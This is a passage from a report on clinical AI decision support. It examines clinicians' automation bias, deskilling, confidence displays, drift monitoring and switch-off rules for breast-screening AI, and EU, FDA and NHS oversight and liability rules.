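Trials in sicker patients could detect a benefit with fewer people because bad outcomes are more common. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared usual care with care assisted by AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reports that language-model support raised the share of correct decisions about emergency stroke treatment from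 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. Expert specialists showed no clear gain. These percentages measure doctors' decisions and, like the ratings at Penda, don't show how many patients recover better as a result.

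## Keeping clinicians from relying on the AI too much

Penda's officers often disregarded good advice, but clinicians can also follow bad advice, and then the second opinion stops working as a check. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong in 10% of cases, their errors are independent, and each case has only two possible answers. They disagree in 18% of cases and are both wrong in only 1%, so reviewing the disagreements can catch most errors. If the doctor copies the AI in half the cases, they disagree in only 9% and are both wrong in 5.5%. The extra agreement looks reassuring, but reviewing the disagreements now misses more than five times as many errors.

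Over-reliance can mean several things. With automation bias, a clinician accepts a wrong answer despite evidence against it. With false reassurance, a clinician searches less carefully because the AI has marked nothing, and misses a disease that the AI also missed. Deskilling, or loss of skill, develops more slowly and shows up when the clinician has to work without the AI. These problems need different remedies. For instance, hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has decided may reduce automation bias, but it can't quickly restore a skill that has faded.

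### Counting helpful and harmful changes

To measure automation bias, a hospital needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. It can then calculate how often wrong advice overturns a correct first answer, and how often a clinician with a wrong first answer rejects correct advice. This invented example uses 1,000 cases and the error rates above:

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | After the clinician sees the AI's answer |
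|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 810 | All stay right |
| Right | Wrong | 90 | 18 become wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 90 | 54 become right and 36 stay wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | All stay wrong |

The clinician abandoned a correct first answer in 18 of the 90 cases (20%) where wrong advice contradicted it, and rejected the AI's advice in 36 of the 90 cases (40%) where it would have corrected an error. The AI still reduced total errors from 100 to 64, but a hospital that looked only at the total would miss the 18 patients whose diagnosis the AI made worse and the 36 it could have helped.

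The rate of harmful changes depends heavily on the denominator. The 18 harmful changes are 20% of the cases in which such a change was possible, but only 1.8% of all cases.

### Following wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues drew attention to automation bias in breast screening with a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues measured this bias in 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimate on the screen.

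The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist puts a sample above 25% when it is below, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when participants had only ten seconds per image. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These changes made a right answer wrong 38 times and a wrong answer right 29 times. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but there was no sign that it improved the decisions based on them.

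A widely quoted automation bias rate of 7% comes from those 38 harmful changes. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) describes it as the share of initially correct answers that pathologists abandoned because of wrong advice, but the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates. The rate must be higher among cases where the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, for example, it would be 25%.

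But the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Someone who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later without advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often this happens.

Harmful changes were equally common with and without time pressure, occurring in 19 of the 280 estimates in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of the time pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

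Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate did. Giving two independent estimates equal weight is sensible when they are equally accurate, because averaging them tends to cancel out some of their errors. However, the AI was highly accurate on only about half the images, so participants needed to give its estimate more weight on some images than on others.

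Participants who had more experience, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. A pathologist who feels sure after seeing the AI's answer may simply be reassured that it matches their own.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) showed in a randomised trial in Pakistan that wrong advice can also affect a whole diagnosis (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

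Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which advice each physician had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the flawed advice affected scores only on the three cases where it contained errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

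NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors do not seem to have put many physicians off using it. In a hospital, errors should occur in far fewer than half of cases, so clinicians would have even less reason to be suspicious. Because every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, the trial shows how much worse wrong advice is than right advice, but it can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI.

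### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, either one of five radiologists or an AI, marked suspicious areas with boxes that looked the same either way. One of four other radiologists then accepted, removed or added marks. The researchers randomly chose who read first and whether the second reader knew if the first was a person or the AI.

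After accounting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. This was mainly because second readers removed many of the AI's false marks, but some of those marks may have been unusually easy to reject. Second readers removed 63% of false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The result may therefore reflect the kind of errors the AI made as much as the radiologists' attitude to it.

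Knowing who had read first also helped second readers, who corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. The researchers randomly assigned whether readers knew, so this is better evidence that people judge an opinion more carefully when they know where it came from.

But the second readers also removed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI rather than by radiologists. If the AI supplied about half of the first opinions, as planned, the readers removed roughly 8% of its correct marks. Distrust of AI can't fully explain this, because in six of the 13 cases the reader did not know the AI had made the mark. Most of the cancers were small or subtle, and the AI's many false marks may have made its correct ones less convincing.

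Extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's lower accuracy. The final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did, and sensitivity was 85.2% with the AI first, compared with 90.7%. The readers also saw far more cancers than they would in ordinary screening, which may have made them more alert. Still, the many rejected alerts in PRAIM suggest that staff can also trust AI too little, and that a hospital could make this worse by warning them only about trusting it too much.

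### Searching less after an "all clear"

False reassurance is harder to study because the AI makes no incorrect mark for the clinician to accept or reject. The "normal" tags in PRAIM provided only weak evidence of it.

Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, while software draws a box around anything on the screen that resembles one. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors using AI moved their eyes a shorter distance over the image and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. Shorter eye movements don't prove that anyone missed a polyp, but the risk is real because the software can check only what the camera shows, so it can't detect a polyp behind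 a fold if the doctor doesn't look there.

Merely expecting help may have a similar effect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. This expectation could weaken even a safety net that alerts radiologists only after they have decided, because they know it is there.

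### Whether unaided skill declines

Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In the three months before AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

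The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits.

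The study's other results also make a simple loss of skill less likely. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before the centres had AI. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas to find, though the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors could also have searched less carefully when using AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. In a published reply to critics, the researchers describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

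If the decline is real, it also affects how to interpret trials of AI, many of which compare colonoscopies with and without AI during the same period. In the Polish centres, such a comparison would show AI raising detection from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, but both rates are below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before AI was introduced.

A literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Two others found no decline:

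| Study | Colonoscopies | When doctors worked without AI | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 1,443 at four centres | Between AI-assisted days | Adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI and 22.4% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | 4,712 at one centre | In rooms without AI, while other rooms had it | No decline over three years |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 5,013 at three centres | After the AI had been removed | Polyps of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before AI and 30.0% after |

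Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced ones, the odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 mm were 7% lower after AI than before. The confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a fall as large as the 31% in the Polish study looks unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but not clearly more once they no longer had it. They had gained more than a year of experience by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

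Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' detection fell because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect disappears once AI is removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation less convincing, because the centre it studied also had AI in only half its rooms, and detection without AI did not fall. Another possibility is that the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, which the Norwegian study did not count. For now, the evidence that AI erodes skill is weak, but the Polish study is a good reason for hospitals to measure whether it does.

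### Showing the model's confidence

If clinicians could see which of the AI's answers were doubtful, they could check those more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious, deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light.

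Physicians who saw the benchmark figure and the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much each contributed to the gain, because the same physicians saw both.

The ratings were also averaged from three language models of different families, rather than taken from ChatGPT's confidence in its own answers, so they amounted to a second opinion on its advice. Other models may be good at noticing an error that a researcher has inserted, particularly if they would have answered the case correctly themselves. They might do worse with ChatGPT's natural mistakes, which they could share if they had learned from similar data. The trial's result therefore supports showing an independent check of the AI more strongly than it supports showing a model's own confidence.

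The overall score also doesn't show what physicians do when a wrong answer gets a green light. A high confidence rating could easily make the error more persuasive. This could matter a lot, because in the HER2 test described earlier, the AI's confidence was low for only 24 of its 79 errors, even with the stricter thresholds.

Suppose that pathologists would catch half of the 79 errors if they saw no confidence ratings, leaving about 40. With ratings, they might catch 80% of the 24 low-confidence errors, leaving about five. But the ratings might also make them less careful with high-confidence results. If they caught fewer than 37% of the 55 high-confidence errors, more errors would get through than without ratings. A hospital should therefore test a confidence display on cases where the model gives wrong answers with high confidence, and count the errors staff accept with and without the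 display.

Some displays, such as the brain MRI models' stated confidence and the green results at Penda, are unlikely to pass this kind of test.

### What countermeasures achieve and cost

One strategy is to have clinicians record their own opinion before the software shows them the AI's. Casu, the chief medical officer of a company that makes AI software for pathology, calls this "plausible", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Hiding the AI's answer keeps it from influencing the first look at a case, but people can still abandon a correct answer once they see the advice. Studies that count these reversals have to collect participants' unaided answers first, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6–11%.

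The more certain benefit is the record itself, which lets a hospital calculate how often advice helps and harms. But the process takes time on every case, which led one ARTICULATE PRO hospital to stop early, and it probably saves fewer extra stains. Clinicians may also anchor on a wrong first answer and defend it.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding the AI could backfire where they already defer to it too much, because it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that clinicians may already find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it if something goes wrong. A fairer rule would require a reason whenever clinicians change their first answer in either direction, or keep it despite a serious disagreement with the AI.

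The requirement makes more sense for a safety net whose correct alerts people often dismiss. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts among about 260,000 women, and spending 30 seconds explaining each rejection would have taken less than ten hours in total. Red alerts are far more common at Penda, so the same requirement would take much more staff time there, and staff might give meaningless reasons.

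A hospital can add old cases with known diagnoses to the queue, give some of them wrong AI answers, and see which clinicians follow the wrong advice. The trials by Qazi and colleagues show that deliberate errors can reveal automation bias, but they don't show that regular testing reduces it. Some test cases should include correct AI advice on diagnoses that people often get wrong, so that staff can't pass by distrusting the AI every time.

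If someone who reads 10,000 cases a year received one test case for every 200 real ones, they would read 50 test cases a year, adding only 0.5% to their workload. But 50 cases are too few to measure precisely how often one reader follows wrong advice. If the reader followed it in five of the 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Pooled results for a department would be more reliable. Someone also has to prepare the test cases and make sure that a false result never enters a real patient's record.

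In a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits would show whether skill is declining. It is less clear whether the practice would prevent a decline, because the Polish doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection still fell.

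The risk to patients from turning the AI off on some days depends on how much it helps the doctor. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found larger polyps in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9% before they had it, so turning it off for 100 colonoscopies might mean missing such polyps in about eight patients. The experienced doctors found no more with AI, so their patients would lose little on days without it. Trainees, who most need to learn to search for themselves, could practise on recordings or simulators without putting patients at risk.

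Radiologists and pathologists can avoid much of this problem by reading each case unaided and then checking the AI's answer, so the patient gets both opinions. However, they may put off a decision until they have seen the AI's answer, as one pathologist in ARTICULATE PRO did, so the first reading isn't quite the same as working alone.

The 20-hour training course in the 2025 trial did not stop physicians from following wrong AI advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students and notes that there is still little research on automation bias at this stage of training.

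Practice with the particular system's mistakes may be more useful than a general course. Before the double-reading study, the second readers spent 30 minutes on ten sample cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors. They then corrected many of its false marks, though this study also had no untrained group for comparison. For a department of 50 clinicians, a similar session would take 25 hours of staff time, compared with 1,000 hours for the 20-hour course. A hospital could repeat the short session whenever the software changed, using examples of wrong advice that staff had followed and correct advice that they had dismissed.

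## Monitoring the system and assigning responsibility

Google's breast screening software did well on past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, but when it ran on new ones in London, it flagged two to three times as many women as the first human readers did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes both tests. Google employs some of its authors.

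The first test used mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, but met the researchers' standard, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. That margin is generous for screening, because the first readers recalled only 5.5% of women and a five-point loss would nearly double recalls.

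The researchers also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. Total reading time fell by 32%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the change would shift some work to scarcer staff. About 7% of women would still have needed a second human reader because the AI could not process their images.

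### The live test in London

From November 2023 to February 2024, the software read mammograms from 12 sites run by two London services. Like Penda's shadow mode, this was a silent test, so no woman's care depended on the results. The analysis covered 9,266 women. The AI's reading was typically ready 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading took two days.

The researchers had chosen each service's threshold using its own images from 2016. They reviewed the results after about two weeks. They didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they looked mainly at each reader's recall rate. They wanted the AI's rate to be no more than two points above the first reader's, and they wanted the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. Neither service was within the recall limit, so they raised both thresholds:

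| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought service 1 to the edge of the limit. At service 2, the AI's recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's, so one correction based on two weeks of data was not enough.

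Some of the excess was deliberate, because the researchers had picked thresholds that favoured finding cancers over avoiding false alarms. The AI had also recalled more women than the first reader in the older data, but only by one percentage point (6.5% against 5.5%), compared with an initial gap of seven points in London.

### Why the ranking held while the threshold failed

The AI was as good as before at telling breasts with cancer from those without, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images.

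A model can keep ranking women with cancer above healthy women and still raise far too many alarms. Suppose women who score above a threshold of 60 are recalled. Three healthy women score 20, 40 and 55, and three women with cancer score 70, 80 and 90, so the model makes no errors. A new scanner then produces sharper images that add 10 points to every score. The AUROC is still perfect because it depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed, but the healthy woman who scored 55 now scores 65 and is recalled.

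Kelly and colleagues think that new scanners caused part of the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on one newer model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. Different women were examined on the two machines, so the scanner may not explain the whole difference. The newer model accounted for only 4,692 of the examinations, so it had little influence on the original results. Readers also recalled fewer healthy women in 2023 than in 2016, especially at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

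Testing on local cases is therefore not enough if the cases are old. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study, describes the developer's plan to set the threshold with 10,000 cases from each centre before clinical use. That is enough to estimate a recall rate precisely, but the estimate may not apply if the centre has since replaced the scanner that produced the images. Published studies may not help, because most test one algorithm at one site with one type of machine, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*.

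Raising the threshold also only partly fixes the problem. If a service has both old and new scanners, a threshold of 70 would correct for the new scanner's scores in the example above, but a cancer that scored 65 on the old scanner would no longer trigger a recall. The service would need a separate threshold for each machine. A higher threshold can also bring the recall rate down to its target even if the real problem is that the model no longer recognises some cancers. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to deal with moderate drift but think large changes in imaging may require retraining the model.

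### Why drift is hard to see when disease is rare

Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week and the AI normally flags 5% of them. The weekly count will usually vary by chance between about 36 and 64. If the rate jumped to 12%, as it did in London, staff would see about 120 flags and notice within days. A rise to 6% would mean about 60 flags, which is within the usual range, so staff would need about a month of data to notice it.

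A fall in sensitivity is much harder to notice. At the rate in the London test, a service screening 1,000 women a week would find about eight cancers. If the AI went from flagging 90% of these cancers to flagging 80%, it would miss one or two a week instead of about one. The service would need roughly 70 to 80 cancers, or nine to ten weeks of screening, to have a good chance of detecting the change. The count would also leave out cancers that both the AI and the human readers had missed.

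The weekly figures also change with the mix of patients. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, a study of 401,682 women in England, first readers recalled 9.57% of women at their first screen but only 3.90% at later ones, when earlier images are available for comparison. If first screens went from 20% to 40% of a week's work, the recall rate would rise from 5.0% to 6.2% even if people read the images the same way.

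The comparison between the AI and people also depends on this mix of first and later screens. In Google's older data, the AI recalled fewer women than the first reader at first screens (7.1% against 11.8%), but more at later ones (about 6.4% against 4.5%, going by the published totals). A week with many first screens could therefore hide an increase in false alarms at later screens. A service should compare the AI's recall rate with the first reader's separately for first and later screens.

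Small groups of patients are the hardest to monitor. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the cancer detection rate in their own live test, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. If a group made up 5% of the women at a service that screens 50,000 a year, the service would need eight to ten years to reach that number. Services will have to pool their data, and many will first have to record it properly, since the study found that records of ethnicity at NHS sites were often incomplete.

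### A monitoring plan

A hospital should first run the system silently on current patients, using the scanners, software version and threshold it plans to use after launch. Eight weeks was enough to reveal the threshold problem in London, though Kelly and colleagues would have preferred a longer period. The hospital should launch only after the flag rate has stayed within its limit for several weeks at the final threshold, a standard that service 2 would not have met.

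After launch, some useful signals arrive much sooner than others. The staff named in the last column are suggestions, but each signal needs one person responsible for checking it.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | Who looks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged, share the AI can't process | Same day | A faulty connection, a new scanner setting, a badly placed threshold | Imaging or laboratory systems manager |
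| Share of AI answers that clinicians override | Within a week | Poor alerts, alert fatigue or growing deference to the AI | Lead clinician |
| Random audit of cases the AI confidently called normal | Weeks | Confident misses that a person can recognise | A clinician who doesn't know the AI's answer |
| Biopsies and other follow-up tests | Weeks to months | The share of flags that were right, and known cancers the AI did not flag | Lead clinician |
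| Interval cancers | Up to three years in the NHS, which screens every three years | Cancers that the whole process missed | Screening quality team |
| Cancers found at the next screen | About three years | Cancers that an earlier reading might have caught | Screening quality team |

The signals that arrive quickly, such as the flag rate, mostly measure the AI's behaviour, and reviewers have to wait for the slower ones to learn whether it was right. A steady flag rate offers some reassurance, but a model could flag 5% of women every week and still be flagging the wrong ones.

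If clinicians override 50% of alerts in January and 20% in June, the alerts may have improved, or staff may have stopped questioning them. The hospital can find out which by having someone re-read a sample of the cases where clinicians accepted the alert, without seeing the AI's answer. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises organisations to record overrides and use the patterns in monitoring and training. Recording overrides requires software that can store both the AI's opinion and the clinician's. At the time of the London test, the national screening system could not automatically record the AI's results, and eight of the nine services that the researchers interviewed still used paper to direct the work.

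The audit of cases the model confidently called normal has to run all year, because results from before a change of scanner or software are weak evidence of how the model performs afterwards. The sample sizes calculated earlier for closed cases also apply here. A hospital that can do 3,000 checks a year could mix about 60 a week into ordinary work, then add more after any change.

Hospitals need to break down every signal by scanner and, where there are enough cases, by patient group. Scanner checks are quick because each machine produces hundreds of examinations a month. For small patient groups, a hospital can track flag rates monthly and work with other hospitals to review missed cancers over several years.

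A fixed set of old cases can help a hospital find out why its flag rate has changed. Suppose it keeps 500 cases with known diagnoses and runs them through the software every month. If their scores change, the software has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update. If their scores stay the same but the flag rate for new cases has risen, the cause is more likely to be the new images, the patients or the way staff select cases. Before accepting any update, the hospital should also run the old cases through the new version and look at every case whose result would change. It should then run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing staff the new version's results.

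### When to switch the system off

Before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system, the hospital should write a rule for when to stop using it. The limits in the London test are a reasonable starting point for screening. For example, the hospital could stop using results from the AI if its recall rate was more than two percentage points above the first reader's for two weeks in a row. It could stop immediately if the software returned results for the wrong patient, or if an audit found two serious misses on the same type of scanner. Any clinician should be able to pause the system, and a named lead should decide when to restart it.

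Switching the AI off is harder if the hospital has already reassigned the staff time it saved. In Google's simulation, people did 133,943 initial readings with the AI as second reader and 249,916 without it. A service that turned the AI off would have 87% more initial readings to do. It needs an agreement with neighbouring services, extra sessions or a plan for delaying routine screening. Otherwise managers will be under pressure to leave a faulty system on.

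The hospital also has to decide what to do about patients the system has already assessed. If a scanner update on 1 March caused a problem that staff noticed on 20 March, someone should review the cases from those 19 days, starting with the ones that no person had read. The hospital can do this only if it has stored the software version, threshold, score and scanner for every case.

### European rules

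The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret and override the results, and stop the system safely. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

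Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what the Act's reference to this bias means in law. Requiring awareness of the bias is weak in practice, since a 20-hour course did not stop the physicians in the Pakistani trial from following wrong advice. A developer could probably meet the requirement as worded with an on-screen warning, but a hospital needs to measure how often its staff follow wrong advice.

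The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the date at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A system on the market before that date will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If an exempt system is intended for public authorities, its developer and users must still comply by 2 August 2030. Hospitals already have a lighter duty under the amended Act to support their staff's understanding of AI, and EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

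The 2028 duty may change before it takes effect. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, says the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for such products into the laws for each sector, but governments insisted on keeping both sets of rules. A separate December 2025 proposal to simplify the medical device laws would take these devices out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Commission could still apply particular requirements to them through further legislation.

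### American rules

In the United States, much depends on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises clinicians is exempt. It must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or similar measurements.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
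3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms, CT scans or pathology slides fails the first condition, so it remains a device. An American equivalent of Penda's AI Consult, which reads only clinicians' notes, could be exempt for some uses. But the FDA thinks clinicians don't have time to review the basis for advice when a decision is urgent, so a warning about a patient in immediate danger would probably fail the fourth condition. A developer would also have to explain in plain language how the system works and how well it performed in validation.

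The guidance doesn't bind anyone, but it shows how the FDA intends to apply the law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a version issued earlier that month, explains that the FDA has become more flexible since 2022, when it expected exempt software to offer more than one option. The agency now says it will not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that makes a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Cooley also criticises the agency for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. The criticism is fair, but later experiments with pathologists and physicians suggest the concern is justified.

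Updates to a device can also need FDA review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a developer can get planned changes approved in advance, without a new submission for each one. The plan has to list the changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their effects. A hospital should ask for the list to see which parts of the model may change after purchase. The hospital still needs its own tests, because an update that improves the model's average performance can make it worse on one hospital's scanner.

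In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency hopes to finalise its general guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI.

American laboratories also answer to accreditors such as the College of American Pathologists. The college's *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) says that its latest inspection checklists reflect advances in digital pathology and in samples that patients collect themselves. Newitt (2026) explains that the changes are meant to ensure that digital platforms work as intended. A platform can display every slide perfectly even when the model reading them has drifted, so a laboratory should check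 the platform and the model separately.

### The NHS rule on human readers

Kelly and colleagues note that the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers for each mammogram. In their simulation, the AI replaces one of these readers, so a service can't adopt that arrangement until the national guidelines change. An AI that only adds a check after double reading, as in GEMINI, keeps both human readings.

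The requirement takes a lot of staff time, but it also protects women from an AI that fails unnoticed. If the AI in London had been an extra reader with a badly set threshold, the main result would have been too many arbitrations. But if it had replaced a reader and drifted toward flagging too few women, some cancers would not have had a second chance of being detected. Staff would have had little reason to complain, because fewer flags mean less work.

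### When the AI flagged the disease and the clinician disagreed

Software can't be sued, so a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis has to make a claim against a clinician, a hospital or the software's maker. In the United States and the UK, a patient claiming negligence has to show that care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused the harm. For patients treated by the NHS, the hospital trust is normally liable for its employees' negligence.

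Overruling an AI is not negligent in itself. In PRAIM, only about one in 11 of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, so a careful radiologist would reject most of them. The legal question is whether the clinician had good reason to reject the particular alert. A note such as "unchanged since 2021" helps show that they did, while closing the alert after one second suggests that they did not.

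Jurors may judge the clinician more harshly than this reasoning suggests. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. The cancer case showed the same pattern. Participants were generally more lenient when they heard how often the AI made mistakes.

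That last finding gives hospitals another reason to monitor their systems. If a hospital can show that 90% of its AI's alerts were false, it has evidence that a doctor acted reasonably in rejecting one. Without such figures, a jury may hear only that the computer found the disease and the doctor ignored it. However, the percentages do not predict verdicts, because these participants read a short written case on their own, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence.

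An earlier experiment on treatment decisions suggests that jurors also consider whether the advice was conventional. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received an AI's advice on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of being held liable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

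### When the AI gave an all clear

If a clinician also read the case as normal, that reading can still be challenged. The AI's agreement may support an argument that the disease was hard to see, but it does not prove it, because AI and people can miss the same obvious lesion. In the 2025 experiment, about 50% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, which was not clearly different from the 56% who did so when there was no AI. A second opinion that agrees may therefore give a clinician little protection.

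Professional bodies also place the final decision with the clinician. CAP Today (2026) quotes the College of American Pathologists' statement to Congress in February: "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." The college wants local pathologists to evaluate how well AI systems perform. The college represents pathologists, so it has an interest in protecting their role, but leaving the diagnosis to pathologists at least lets patients know who is responsible. This arrangement is fair only if the pathologist has enough time and information to disagree with the AI.

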